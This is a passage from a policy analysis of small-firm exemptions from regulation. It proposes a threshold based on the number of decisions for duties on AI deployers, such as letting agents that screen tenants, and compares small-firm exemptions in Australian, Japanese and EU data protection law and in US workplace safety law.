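The study's estimates of oversight costs and of how costs vary with firm size are more useful. Renda and colleagues put human oversight, the requirement closest to what a deployer does, at €7,764 a year: €6,400 for a tenth of a data scientist's time, €500 for software and €864 for other staff time, much of it training. They stress that this figure is very uncertain, and a letting agent would not hire a data scientist for a tenth of their time, but it gives a rough idea of scale. They also estimate that a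 developer with 100 staff and no quality management system would pay €264,400 to €401,450 in the first year, while one with 50 staff would pay €216,000 to €319,000. Halving the firm's size cuts the bill by only about a fifth, which illustrates the fixed-cost argument, although the researchers assumed, rather than measured, that half of most set-up and audit costs are fixed.

### What the theory supports

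Bradford models the fixed-cost argument in *Does Size Matter?* He imagines a Federal Footwear Agency that orders makers of basketball shoes to limit how high their shoes let players jump. Every maker has to read the rule and redesign its shoes, whatever its sales, and then pay for extra material on each pair. Each maker's total cost is therefore a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with its size. The benefit, fewer injuries, starts at zero and also grows with size. Even if the rule is worth having overall, its cost must exceed its benefit for firms below some size.

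Richard Pierce, another American law professor, took the opposite view in the 1990s. He argued that small firms cause more than their share of harms such as pollution, injuries and discrimination, so exempting them lifts the rule where it would do the most good. Bradford answers that his model supports exemptions however the rule's benefits vary with firm size. This is right for very small firms, because a firm with hardly any customers can do them only limited harm yet still faces the full fixed cost of complying. But if Pierce is right about the harm, the line should be lower, perhaps so low that few real firms fall below it. Bradford himself finds the case "more ambiguous" once he counts the practical costs of running an exemption.

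The economists William Brock and David Evans studied tiered duties in the 1980s. In their model, regulation works like a tax on output, and the regulator can tell an efficient firm from an inefficient one. Kaplow drops both assumptions. In his model, the regulator sees only how much a firm produces, and firms can shrink to escape the rule.

His most surprising result is that higher compliance costs need not justify a higher threshold. Suppose lawmakers raise the threshold slightly. The firms that drop below it are those for which complying and shrinking were about equally profitable. Such a firm loses about as much in sales as it saves on compliance, so only the effect on other people remains. The firm does more harm per customer, because the rule no longer binds it, but it has fewer customers. Either effect can be larger, and in some cases the best threshold is zero, however much compliance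 costs.

Reducing a firm's output prevents less harm when the firm is a letting agent than when it is a factory. A factory that makes less pollutes less, but if an agent lets fewer flats, the applicants go to another agent, who may use the same AI tool.

Kaplow also points out that fines and lawsuits work badly against small firms, which may be unable to pay and have less reputation to lose. Economists usually give this as a reason to regulate in advance instead of relying on victims to sue. A small-firm exemption removes the advance regulation and leaves the rejected tenant with only a lawsuit, against the kind of defendant least likely to pay her anything.

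### A rule for drawing the line

Bradford's model implies a simple rule if firms do not change their behaviour to avoid it. Suppose a deployer makes *n* decisions about people a year. A duty prevents harm worth an average of *h* per decision and costs the firm *v* per decision, for instance to send a notice. The firm also pays a fixed cost *F* each year, and supervising it costs the regulator *e*.

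Covering the firm prevents harm worth *nh* and costs *F* + *nv* + *e*. The duty is worth imposing if the first amount is larger, which rearranges to:

*n*(*h* − *v*) > *F* + *e*

The line is therefore at (*F* + *e*) / (*h* − *v*) decisions a year. If *h* is no greater than *v*, the duty is not worth its cost at any firm, so large firms should be exempt too.

If *F* = $10,000, *e* = $500, *h* = $8 and *v* = $1, the line is $10,500 / $7, or 1,500 decisions a year. The four values are invented, although $10,000 is close to the EU study's estimate for human oversight, about $9,100 at the exchange rate it used. *h* would be $8 if, for example, the duty prevented one wrongful refusal in every 250 decisions and each wrongful refusal cost the applicant $2,000.

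A letting agent that has 20 staff and screens 3,000 applicants a year assesses many more people than a workshop that has 60 staff and hires ten people from 200 applicants.

| Firm | Staff | Decisions a year | Harm avoided, less cost per decision | Fixed cost plus regulator's cost | Net gain from covering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting agent | 20 | 3,000 | $21,000 | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| Workshop | 60 | 200 | $1,400 | $10,500 | −$9,100 |

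A threshold of 50 staff would wrongly exempt the letting agent and wrongly cover the workshop. *AI Act* (2025), an assessment by Ireland's Department of Enterprise of the Act's effect on small firms, finds a similar problem with exempting small developers. Software spreads so easily that a small supplier can affect millions of people, and excluding small suppliers from the high-risk rules could "seriously undermine" trust in AI.

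### When firms share the cost

The line depends heavily on whether each firm pays the fixed cost alone. If 100 clients of one vendor share a single assessment of its tool, each pays $100 instead of $10,000. The line then falls to $600 / $7, or about 86 decisions, which puts even the workshop above it.

Bradford describes small American firms buying standardised "prototype" pension plans, which were cheaper than individual ones because the seller could spread the cost of designing them over all its clients. A screening company could similarly spread the cost of preparing an impact assessment or a notice to applicants.

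But firms could not share the whole cost, since each still has to review its own refusals. If they can share only half of the $10,000, each pays $5,050 and the line drops to about 790 decisions, roughly half the original figure.

The table shows how much also depends on *h*, with the other costs as before.

| Harm avoided per decision | Line if each firm pays the full fixed cost | Line if 100 firms share it |
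|---|---|---|
| $2 | 10,500 decisions | 600 |
| $4 | 3,500 | 200 |
| $8 | 1,500 | 86 |
| $16 | 700 | 40 |
| $50 | 214 | 12 |

Across this range the threshold moves from 12 decisions a year to 10,500, so setting an exact one mostly means guessing *h*. In the last column the regulator's $500 is five-sixths of the cost, so cheaper supervision would lower the threshold more than any further saving by the firms.

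The rule also works better when applied to each duty separately than to a whole law. Telling applicants about a tool has almost no fixed cost once somebody has written a template, so the size threshold for that duty should be very low. Testing the tool for bias has a high fixed cost and does little good at a firm with too few applicants for the test to detect bias. Colorado's 2024 act roughly followed this logic by exempting small firms from the assessment but not the notice. California's thresholds don't, because they exempt a firm from all duties or none.

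Some people will reject the calculation altogether, because an applicant loses the same home whether her landlord screened 30 people that year or 3,000, yet the rule denies her protection if too few others applied. Anyone who thinks a landlord owes every applicant an explanation should want no size threshold for that duty, whatever the value of *h*. This objection is much weaker for duties whose benefit comes from finding patterns across many applicants.

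### Firms that stay below the line

Any threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. Unusually many firms there have exactly 49 employees, a pattern economists call bunching.

Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied this spike in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. Without the rules, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. They compared the actual distribution with the smooth one their model predicted, and estimated from the difference that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the loss at 3.4% of French GDP, or 0.9% if wages could fall freely.

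Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, fitted a different model to the same line and found a much smaller effect. In theirs, a firm reaching 50 employees for the first time pays a one-off cost of about a year of an average employee's salary, and then a payroll tax of only 0.04%. Removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. The spike shows that firms respond to the line, but the estimated loss of output depends on the model.

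Later research found that part of the spike is misreporting by firms that have more than the 49 employees they report. This makes the economic cost smaller, since a firm that lies about its size has not turned down any business. But misreporting may be worse for the people the rules protect. A firm that really stays at 49 is at least smaller than it would have been, while one with 60 staff that reports 49 avoids the duties and still does everything a covered firm does.

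A single AI duty would probably distort firms much less than the French rules, which impose many obligations at once. Adding it to a threshold that already triggers several others is riskier, because a firm deciding whether to hire its fiftieth worker weighs them all together. Kaplow also cites evidence from American securities law that companies stayed small to avoid reporting rules. A deployer may be able to grow without crossing a headcount threshold, either by using contractors, as Medvi did, or by having AI do the work of the next person it would have hired.

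Firms could still try to stay just below a line based on decisions. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* reports that firms in California clustered just below the emissions threshold for the state's carbon market. A letting agent near 1,500 applicants could stop accepting applications once it had 20 for each flat, or count a household as one applicant instead of two. Regulators would need a clear definition of a decision, and could check a firm's count against the developer's usage records.

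The threshold would also need to change over time. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to provide a way to change both a threshold's level and the quantity it measures. This matters for AI deployers because the fixed cost per client falls as vendors take over more of the paperwork, so a threshold that was reasonable when each firm wrote its own assessment will exempt too many firms.

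## What happened when data protection law exempted small firms?

Australia, Japan and the EU each exempted small firms from some or all of their data protection law. Australia's exemption has lasted 25 years, although two official reviews recommended ending it. Japan ended its exemption after 12 years. The EU's exemption lifts a single duty and has such wide exceptions that hardly any firm benefits. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm exempt firms did in Australia or Japan, largely because exempt firms don't have to report.

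### Australia's A$3 million line

Australia's Privacy Act has applied to the private sector since December 2001. Its core principles govern how organisations collect, use, secure and disclose personal information. A business with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less is a "small business operator" and is generally exempt from them. About 95% of Australian businesses fall below that threshold.

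Some small businesses lose the exemption because of what they do. Private health services, credit reporting bodies, federal government contractors and businesses that trade in personal information must follow the act whatever their turnover. So must the operators of residential tenancy databases, which are private lists of tenants whom agents have reported for arrears or damage. But a small letting agent that consults such a list and turns someone away is still exempt.

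Such an agent can be fairly large. If it charges 8% of rents that average A$2,000 a month, it earns A$1,920 a year per flat, so it could manage about 1,560 flats before its turnover passed A$3 million.

The Australian Law Reform Commission recommended ending the exemption in 2008, and a government review of the act did so again in February 2023. The review argued mainly that a firm's turnover no longer indicates how much personal information it holds or how badly a leak could hurt someone. Comparable countries had no such exemption, and in 2001 European data protection authorities had called it a weakness in Australian law. But the review said that before repealing the exemption, the government should study the impact, develop support with small businesses, and find ways for them to comply in proportion to the risk. The government agreed in principle.

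Small-business groups replied that their members had no privacy staff and could not absorb another fixed cost. That objection is fair for a firm's first privacy policy but weaker for the act's continuing duties. Many of those duties require only steps that are reasonable in the circumstances, so a bakery with a mailing list would have to do much less than a bank. Not all business groups wanted to keep the exemption. The AIIA, which represents the technology industry, called it "anomalous when compared with other mature jurisdictions" (AIIA 2024).

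The government left repeal of the small-firm exemption out of its first round of reforms in 2024. *Privacy Act reforms enter parliament without boldest changes* (How) reported that repeal would have to wait until after the next election. A note by the law firm Allens, *First tranche of privacy reforms bring progress but no long-term clarity* (2024), adds that the Greens tried and failed to bring forward some of the postponed reforms.

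Under the 2024 reforms, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies, from 10 December 2026, how they use software in decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty applies only to organisations that already fall under the Privacy Act, so most small letting agents can use software to rank applicants without disclosing it. As California did with its ADMT rules, Australia limited a duty about decisions with a threshold that lawmakers had chosen for another purpose, in Australia's case a quarter of a century earlier.

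### Money-laundering law covers the buyer but not the tenant

On 1 July 2026 Australia extended its anti-money-laundering rules to lawyers, conveyancers, accountants, estate agents and dealers in high-value goods. These firms must now check their clients' identities and report suspicious dealings. The change also brought many of them under the Privacy Act, because a small firm that reports under the money-laundering rules loses some of its exemption from that Act.

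When a small firm has to report under the money-laundering rules, the Privacy Act covers only its activities connected with those rules. A small estate agent must protect the passport scan it takes from someone selling a house, but its files on rejected tenants can remain outside the act because the money-laundering rules do not regulate ordinary letting and property management. All IT Services (2026), an IT supplier, therefore goes too far in telling these firms that they "already lost that exemption".

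Parliament extended privacy law to these firms because they might help criminals move money, and their clients' need for more privacy was secondary. As a result, the law covers some of the files in an agent's office but not those on tenants. An agent with one filing system may find it easier to treat all files alike, which would give tenants some protection in practice but no right to insist on it.

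State law may fill some of the gap. Kaliyanda's speech to the New South Wales parliament, *Residential Tenancies Amendment (Protection of Personal Information) Bill 2025*, describes renters who apply for dozens of homes, upload sensitive documents to several platforms and never learn who has them. The bill she supported would regulate how landlords and agents handle that information.

### What the 2026 draft does with the exemption

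On 31 August 2026 the government published a draft of its second round of reforms. The draft keeps the small-business exemption, so most companies could still justify collecting more information than they need. *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), the announcement from the Attorney-General's portfolio, nevertheless says that "companies can no longer justify collecting more information than they need". All IT Services points out that the A$3 million threshold remains, contrary to several widely shared articles. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Privacy Reform* (2026), covers roughly 40 proposals and does not mention the exemption.

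One way a small business can currently lose the exemption is by disclosing personal information for a "benefit, service or advantage", a test that Crompton and Shao (2026) describe as "buried in the small-business exemption". The Attorney-General's Department's draft *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026) would replace this test with a new definition of "trade". A firm would be trading personal information if it disclosed it for money or other consideration, or for direct marketing. There are exceptions, such as when the recipient needs the information to supply something the person asked for.

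According to the consultation paper, the marketing part may include disclosures through cookies and pixels, the small pieces of code that let advertisers follow visitors between websites. A bakery that puts an advertising pixel on its website might therefore lose its exemption for the whole business, whereas a small estate agent under the money-laundering rules loses only part of its exemption. A letting agent that ranks tenants with AI but doesn't advertise this way would stay exempt.

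A small firm that buys personal information keeps the exemption if the people concerned agreed to the collection. The current act has a similar exception for firms that sell personal information, which the draft does not change. The 2023 review recommended that small firms trading in personal information fall under the act even if they had consent.

The bill's definition of a trade is also circular. It covers disclosures by an "organisation", but the Privacy Act's definition of that word excludes small business operators. On a literal reading, a small firm must already have lost its exemption before a disclosure can count as the trade that removes it. A court would probably interpret the bill according to its purpose, but it would be better to fix the wording first.

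A further change would affect the suppliers of small firms. The draft distinguishes controllers, which decide why to use personal information, from processors, which handle it on a controller's written instructions. A processor would keep only its duties on openness and security, and the controller would be responsible for the rest. Mallesons' *Seeking to strike the right balance* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that this relief applies only if both firms fall under the act. A screening company could therefore count as a processor when it follows a large letting chain's instructions, but might owe the full set of duties when it does the same work for an exempt agent.

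This gives the tenant somebody to hold responsible, but it also makes small customers more expensive to serve. The supplier would have to answer for matters it may not control, such as whether the agent needed the applicant's bank statements.

The regulator can already act against some suppliers. *A new era for privacy* (Rountree, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) discusses a decision by the Privacy Commissioner against the company behind 2Apply, a platform for rental applications. The Commissioner found that the company collected information it did not reasonably need and used misleading design to obtain it. The decision is under appeal. If it stands, it could change what applicants hand over to every agent that uses the platform, whatever the agent's turnover.

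The Attorney-General's Department closed its consultation on 18 September 2026 and described the bill as subject to further consideration. Rountree and colleagues reported that the government intended to introduce legislation before the end of the year, but that neither the draft nor the consultation paper gave a timetable for the new rules to take effect. They had seen no assessment of the bill's regulatory impact. The draft doesn't propose repeal, so such an assessment would not settle that question.

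Even after 25 years of the exemption, Australia's official figures don't show what most small businesses do with people's information. The duty to report serious data breaches applies only to organisations under the act, and people generally cannot make a privacy complaint to the regulator about a firm outside it.

### The EU's exemption for firms with fewer than 250 staff

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to firms of every size. Article 30 requires them to keep a written record of how they use personal data, including the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, and who receives the data. Under Article 30(5), an organisation with fewer than 250 staff need not keep this record unless one of three exceptions applies:

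- its use of the data is likely to pose a risk to people's rights and freedoms;
- its use of the data is more than occasional;
- the data include special categories, such as health, or criminal convictions.

Meeting any one of these exceptions means that a use of data must be recorded. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities explained that a small employer regularly handles data about its own staff, so this use is not occasional and belongs in the record. The firm may leave out only uses that meet none of the exceptions. Practically every business with employees runs a payroll, and most also keep regular customer files, so the exemption covers little more than occasional uses such as a one-off mailing.

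The exemption may even have made compliance harder. A firm has to examine each use of data to find out whether it can leave that use out of its records, and examining it is much of the work of recording it. An owner who remembers only the 250-employee threshold may also wrongly believe that the firm doesn't have to keep any records.

In May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the exemption's threshold from 250 to 750 staff and requiring records only for data uses likely to pose a high risk. The second change matters much more, although the first attracted most of the attention. The Commission counted about 38,000 small mid-caps, while the EU has well over 20 million small and medium-sized firms, nearly all of which already had fewer than 250 staff and so gained almost nothing from the higher threshold. The proposal was separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that became law in July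 2026, and needed its own approval from the Parliament and the Council.

A letting agent that used AI to rank tenants would probably gain nothing from the proposal, because the GDPR already treats extensive automated evaluation of people as high-risk if it leads to decisions that significantly affect them. The agent would still have to keep its record of the ranking tool, even though a bakery could stop documenting its payroll processing. For rejected applicants, the risk of the processing is a much better dividing line than 250 or 750 staff.

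### Japan counted people instead of staff

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information, which took full effect in April 2005, exempted a business if its databases had never held information on more than 5,000 people in the previous six months. Of the exemptions described here, this one comes closest to a threshold based on how many people a firm affects. A letting agent with 4,000 flats would soon have passed 5,000 people once it counted couples, former tenants and unsuccessful applicants, however few staff it had.

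Japan's parliament voted in 2015 to abolish the exemption for small databases, and the change took effect on 30 May 2017. One reason was that cheap computing allowed very small firms to hold and combine revealing information. Another was that a leak can do the same damage to a person whether the database has 500 names or 50,000. Japan also wanted the EU to recognise its law as adequate, so that companies could move personal data out of Europe more freely, and the exemption was an obstacle. The EU granted that recognition in January 2019, after Japan had also agreed to additional safeguards for European data.

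Japan's old 5,000-person threshold for exemption now helps determine how demanding a firm's security duties are. Official guidelines describe simpler security measures for firms with 100 or fewer employees, but a firm cannot use them if it holds data on more than 5,000 people or handles data on behalf of others. A tiny company with a very large customer base, such as Medvi, would therefore get no relief, though it would if the test used headcount alone.

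Little is known about whether repeal made people safer or cost small firms much. Japan did not require firms to report serious leaks until April 2022, so there is no consistent data on breaches before and after the change. There also seems to be no published study comparing firms just above and below the old threshold, although a sharp threshold removed on a known date is well suited to such a study. Japan has not reversed the repeal, but this does not show that small firms found the law easy to follow, because they may have ignored it.

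### What the GDPR cost small firms

The GDPR applies almost fully to small firms, so its effect on them gives some idea of how much an exemption would help. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries and 34 industries by how much their industry sold to the EU before the law took effect. Companies more exposed to the EU market should have been more affected, wherever they were based. The paper estimated that the GDPR reduced exposed companies' profits by about 8% and their sales by about 2%. The fall in profits was almost twice the average for small technology companies, while the paper found no significant effect on large ones.

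That fits the argument that fixed costs hurt small firms most, but the estimate doesn't isolate compliance costs. Profits also fall if a company can no longer use data in ways that people never agreed to, which the law was partly meant to prevent. The companies with the largest losses sold technology, so they are more like AI developers than letting agents.

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare data use by its European customers and similar American ones. After the GDPR, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing. The researchers calculated that the law had raised the cost of data by about 20% on average. Some of the data that firms stopped storing was presumably useful and some was a liability, but the researchers could not separate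 the two.

The GDPR also affected which suppliers firms used. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and their outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and similar services. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so supplier concentration rose by 17%. Both effects had faded by the end of 2018, though perhaps only because websites came to expect little enforcement.

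If something similar happened with AI, extending duties to every small deployer could push them towards a few well-known developers that offer ready-made compliance documents, which would make correlated error more likely. An exemption would avoid this pressure, but small firms have many other reasons to buy the most popular product.

The evidence on breaches by firm size is weaker. In the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, 43% of businesses overall had identified a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 67% of medium-sized firms and 74% of large ones. British data protection law covers firms of every size, so an exemption did not cause this gap. Most of the incidents were phishing attempts, which don't necessarily expose customer data, and large firms have more staff to target and are better at noticing attacks. The survey therefore can't show that customers'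 data are safer with small firms. Complaint data can't show this either, because regulators seldom publish complaints by firm size.

### From personal data to AI decisions

Australia's experience suggests that an exemption for small AI deployers would be hard to remove later. Two reviews, about 15 years apart, concluded that the country's small-business privacy exemption should end, but it remained in place after both. Firms that have never had to comply have a strong reason to resist change, and without records from these firms, reformers lack evidence that might overcome that resistance. By contrast, Colorado could easily repeal its 50-employee exemption because no firm had yet used it.

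Japan managed to repeal its exemption, although outside pressure helped. No large market currently offers AI deployers in other countries a reward for ending an exemption, so lawmakers should not count on similar pressure. A safer course is to write an end date into the exemption and require exempt firms to report enough for lawmakers to judge whether it should continue.

Lawmakers could easily repeat Europe's mistake with AI. If they exempted small deployers from impact assessments "unless they use AI regularly", the exemption would spare almost nobody, since a firm that pays for a tool that ranks applicants uses it for every vacancy. An exception for uses that seriously affect people would do more good, but it would also leave almost nobody exempt, because deployer duties mostly apply only to consequential decisions in the first place.

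That overlap is also the main reason the cost evidence transfers badly to AI law. Data protection law applies to nearly every business, because nearly every business holds names and addresses. Most of the Australian firms below A$3 million in turnover never screen a tenant or price a loan, so an AI law limited to consequential decisions would require little of them even without an exemption. A privacy exemption relieves millions of shops and tradespeople of paperwork for modest risks, while an exemption for small deployers relieves only firms that use software to help decide who gets a home, a job or a loan.

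The harms also differ. A leaked passport scan can hurt someone whatever the firm's intentions, and the victim may find out when a stranger opens an account in her name, whereas a rejected tenant may never discover that software played a part in the decision. Japan's argument that the size of a database makes no difference to the person in it applies at least as strongly to the tenant.

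## What happened when safety law exempted small firms?

In the United States, many firms with ten or fewer staff are exempt from keeping injury records and from planned safety inspections. Small workplaces have the lowest reported injury rates but the highest death rates, so many of their injuries probably go unrecorded. The exemptions seem to explain little of the difference in death rates, because the small sites of mid-sized firms are not exempt and have even higher death rates.

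### What the smallest firms are spared

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets and enforces most American workplace safety standards. The standards apply to both small and large firms, but the smallest get some relief from paperwork and inspections.

Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, exempt a company from keeping a log of injuries and illnesses if it never had more than ten employees during the previous calendar year. According to the training provider OSHAcademy, the count covers the whole company, so a branch with eight staff is not exempt if its chain employs more than ten people. Every employer must still report a death, an amputation, the loss of an eye or an injury that puts a worker in hospital. OSHA or the Bureau of Labor Statistics can also tell an exempt firm in writing to keep records, which lets the government collect data from some small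 firms without requiring all of them to keep a log.

Congress attaches the relief from inspections to OSHA's budget each year. OSHA's *Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations under the Annual Appropriations Act* (2024) explains the conditions. The firm must have had no more than ten employees for the past 12 months, and its industry must have a below-average rate of injuries that lead to time off, lighter work or a change of job. OSHA's 2026 update gives the average as 1.4 cases per 100 workers.

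Small farms get a much broader exemption. OSHA cannot spend any money enforcing its standards on a farm that has ten or fewer employees, not counting the owner's close family, and has had no temporary labour camp in the past year. It cannot even offer the farmer safety training.

| What OSHA may do | Small firm in a low-hazard industry | Small farm |
|---|---|---|
| Planned safety inspection | No | No |
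| Planned health inspection (for example, for toxic dust) | Yes | No |
| Inspection after a current employee complains | Yes, but with limited fines | No |
| Inspection after a death | Yes | No |
| Inspection after a single amputation | Usually no | No |
| Advice and training | Yes | No |

Some of these limits are hard to defend. A small firm in a low-hazard industry must report that a worker has lost a hand, but OSHA usually can't investigate unless a second worker went to hospital or there is an imminent danger. An inspector who arrives and finds the firm is exempt has to leave. If OSHA discovers the exemption only after an inspection, it can't even send the firm a letter about the safety hazards it found.

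Exempt firms have the same legal duty to protect workers as other employers. Congress has removed most federally funded enforcement against them, but states with their own safety programmes can use their own funds to enforce the law. Small firms also pay lower fines. According to the Department of Labor, a 70% reduction that once applied to firms with up to ten employees now applies to those with up to 25.

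### Fewer reported injuries but more deaths

Small workplaces look very safe in the official injury figures. The table shows injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2023, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfatal occupational injury and illness rates by establishment size* (2025).

| Workers at the site | All private industry | Health care and social assistance | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
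| 1–10 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 11–49 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 50–249 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 250–999 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 or more | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The injury rate at the smallest sites is about a third of the rate at sites with 50 to 249 workers. The ratio was similar in 2006, when the rates were 1.9 and 5.5, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational injuries and illnesses and establishment size* (2007). The gap also appears within health care and within retail, so it isn't just because small firms tend to be in safer industries.

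Deaths show the opposite pattern. Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?*, found that sites with fewer than 20 workers account for most deaths at work and have much higher death rates than larger ones. Their full study for RAND, a research institute, used 17,481 deaths that OSHA investigated from 1992 to 2001. In most of the main industries outside construction, sites with 1 to 19 workers had 4 to 10 times the death rate of the safest size class. Sites with one to four workers had the highest rate. The data leave out most road crashes and assaults, which cause almost half of American deaths at work.

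The study is old, but figures from construction suggest that the pattern persists. In 2001, sites with fewer than 20 employees employed 38.2% of the industry's workers and had 55.5% of its deaths, according to NIOSH's *Worker Health Chartbook 2004* (2004). Risk & Insurance's *Small Construction Firms Account for Half of Industry Fatalities* (2026) reports that they more recently had 36.5% of the workers and about half of the deaths. The death rate at small sites was therefore about twice the rate at larger ones in 2001, and roughly 1.7 times in the more recent figures.

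Part of the explanation must be that small firms fail to record injuries. A sprained back is easy to leave out of a log, especially for a firm that doesn't normally keep one, while a death is very hard to hide. A RAND review of American and British studies found that the more serious the injury, the worse small sites compare with large ones. In Michigan, small workplaces had younger workers and did more construction work, yet reported fewer of the less serious injuries. When researchers in Connecticut surveyed workers directly about muscle and joint disorders, they found a somewhat higher risk in small businesses.

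But underreporting would have to be very high at the smallest sites to explain the whole gap. Some research suggests that the official survey misses perhaps 40% of injuries. If that holds for sites with 50 to 249 workers, their true rate is about 5.2 per 100 workers. The survey would have to miss about 81% of injuries at the smallest sites for their true rate to be the same, and even more for it to be higher, as their death rate is. RAND also compared injuries that caused lost work time with milder ones that needed only medical treatment, and found almost the same pattern by size in both. If small firms were hiding mainly trivial injuries, the two patterns should differ.

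Small sites might also have more of the kinds of accident that kill. RAND found a little evidence for this. If sites with fewer than 20 workers had 40% of the deaths in an industry, they might have 45% to 50% of the electrocutions. That difference is too small to account for a death rate several times higher, which remains only partly explained.

### A small site is not always a small firm

Most earlier research on workplace deaths looked only at the size of the site, but a branch with eight staff can belong to a company with 5,000. RAND separated site size from firm size and found that death rates fell steadily as sites got larger, among firms of the same size. Firm size made much less difference once site size was held constant, and its effect was not in the direction the researchers expected.

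At sites with fewer than 20 workers, the smallest firms had the lowest death rate. The rate rose with the size of the firm and fell again only at firms with 1,000 or more employees. The most dangerous combination was a small site that belonged to a firm with between 20 and 999 employees. (At sites with more than 100 workers the pattern reversed, and the smallest firms had the highest rate. RAND's separate regression, with somewhat different data, did not find this reversal.)

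The researchers' only explanation was that the owner of a very small firm is usually on site and may feel more responsible for the workers than a hired manager would. They had no direct evidence for this. It is plausible, though, that a mid-sized firm lacks both an owner on site and a safety department at head office.

This makes OSHA's ten-employee exemption better than it first appears. Because it counts an employer's whole staff, it exempts small sites run by small firms, which are the safer kind, but still covers small sites run by mid-sized firms. RAND (2006) similarly concluded that small firms with one site might merit lighter regulation and that OSHA should concentrate more on mid-sized firms with small sites.

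### Are exempt firms more dangerous because they are exempt?

RAND's results suggest that small sites without the exemption were more dangerous than those with it. This is evidence that the exemption did not cause most of the extra deaths and that something else about small sites is dangerous. The comparison is imperfect, though, because inspectors are less likely to visit small sites, whoever owns them.

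Small sites may be more dangerous for several reasons. In a survey from the early 1980s, only 2% of sites with 8 to 99 workers employed a safety specialist, compared with 59% of those with 500 or more. Safety training was also much less common at small sites. Insurers base a large firm's workers' compensation premium partly on its own injury record. A small firm's record is too short for that, so it pays close to its industry's average and saves little by preventing an injury. Dangerous kinds of work may also be more common at small sites.

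An owner can't learn much from experience either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) counted 5,070 deaths, or 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers. At that rate, a firm with eight staff would average one death every 3,800 years. Even if its risk were ten times higher, the owner would probably retire without seeing one, and might take this as proof that the firm was safe.

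Weak enforcement could still add to the danger. RAND found that the rate of deaths linked to serious violations of OSHA's standards was much higher at small sites, so better compliance should save some lives there. But death rates at sites exempt from planned inspections fell at least as fast as those at larger sites, so the researchers doubted that ending the exemption would help. That trend is weak evidence, because exempt sites could have improved as fast as larger ones and still had more deaths than if OSHA had been inspecting them all along.

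### What inspections achieve

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator had not inspected. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs (converted from what appear to be logarithms in the paper).

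The researchers took their figures from insurance claims instead of the firms' own logs. Inspectors often make firms keep better logs, so a successful inspection can appear to cause more injuries. In testimony to Congress, Levine reported that the effect lasted at least five years and that inspections did no detectable harm to jobs, pay, sales or survival. The sales estimate was too imprecise to be very reassuring, since it was compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

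Only the choice of firms to inspect was random, although Levine described the study as a randomised trial. The researchers didn't have the list the regulator had drawn from, so they had to find comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. The Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence "moderate", although it was satisfied that the two groups had been similar before the inspections.

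Other research supports the main finding. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random, and found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined results from studies in Europe and North America and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury. Most of those studies were not randomised, so the 25% figure may partly reflect other differences between inspected and uninspected workplaces.

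None of this is direct evidence of what would happen at exempt firms. The California study included only firms in high-hazard industries with at least 10 employees, and their average size was 34 employees. The federal exemption from planned inspections covers firms in low-hazard industries with up to 10 employees, so the two groups don't overlap.

Inspections may well have a larger percentage effect at small firms. RAND cites research from the 1990s that found a greater effect at sites with fewer than 100 employees and none at sites with more than 250. But the benefit appeared only when inspectors found serious violations and imposed fines. Other inspections had no effect or a slightly harmful one, perhaps because managers took a clean result to mean they needn't worry.

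The number of injuries prevented would still be small. A firm with eight staff and the average reported injury rate for its size has 0.08 injuries a year. If an inspection cut that by 9.4% for five years, it would prevent about 0.04 injuries, so OSHA would need some 27 inspections to prevent one injury. Even if the firm recorded only one injury in five, preventing one would take more than five inspections. By comparison, an inspection in the federal programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries. These figures support the fixed-cost argument for a size threshold fairly well, at least for planned visits to firms in low-hazard industries.

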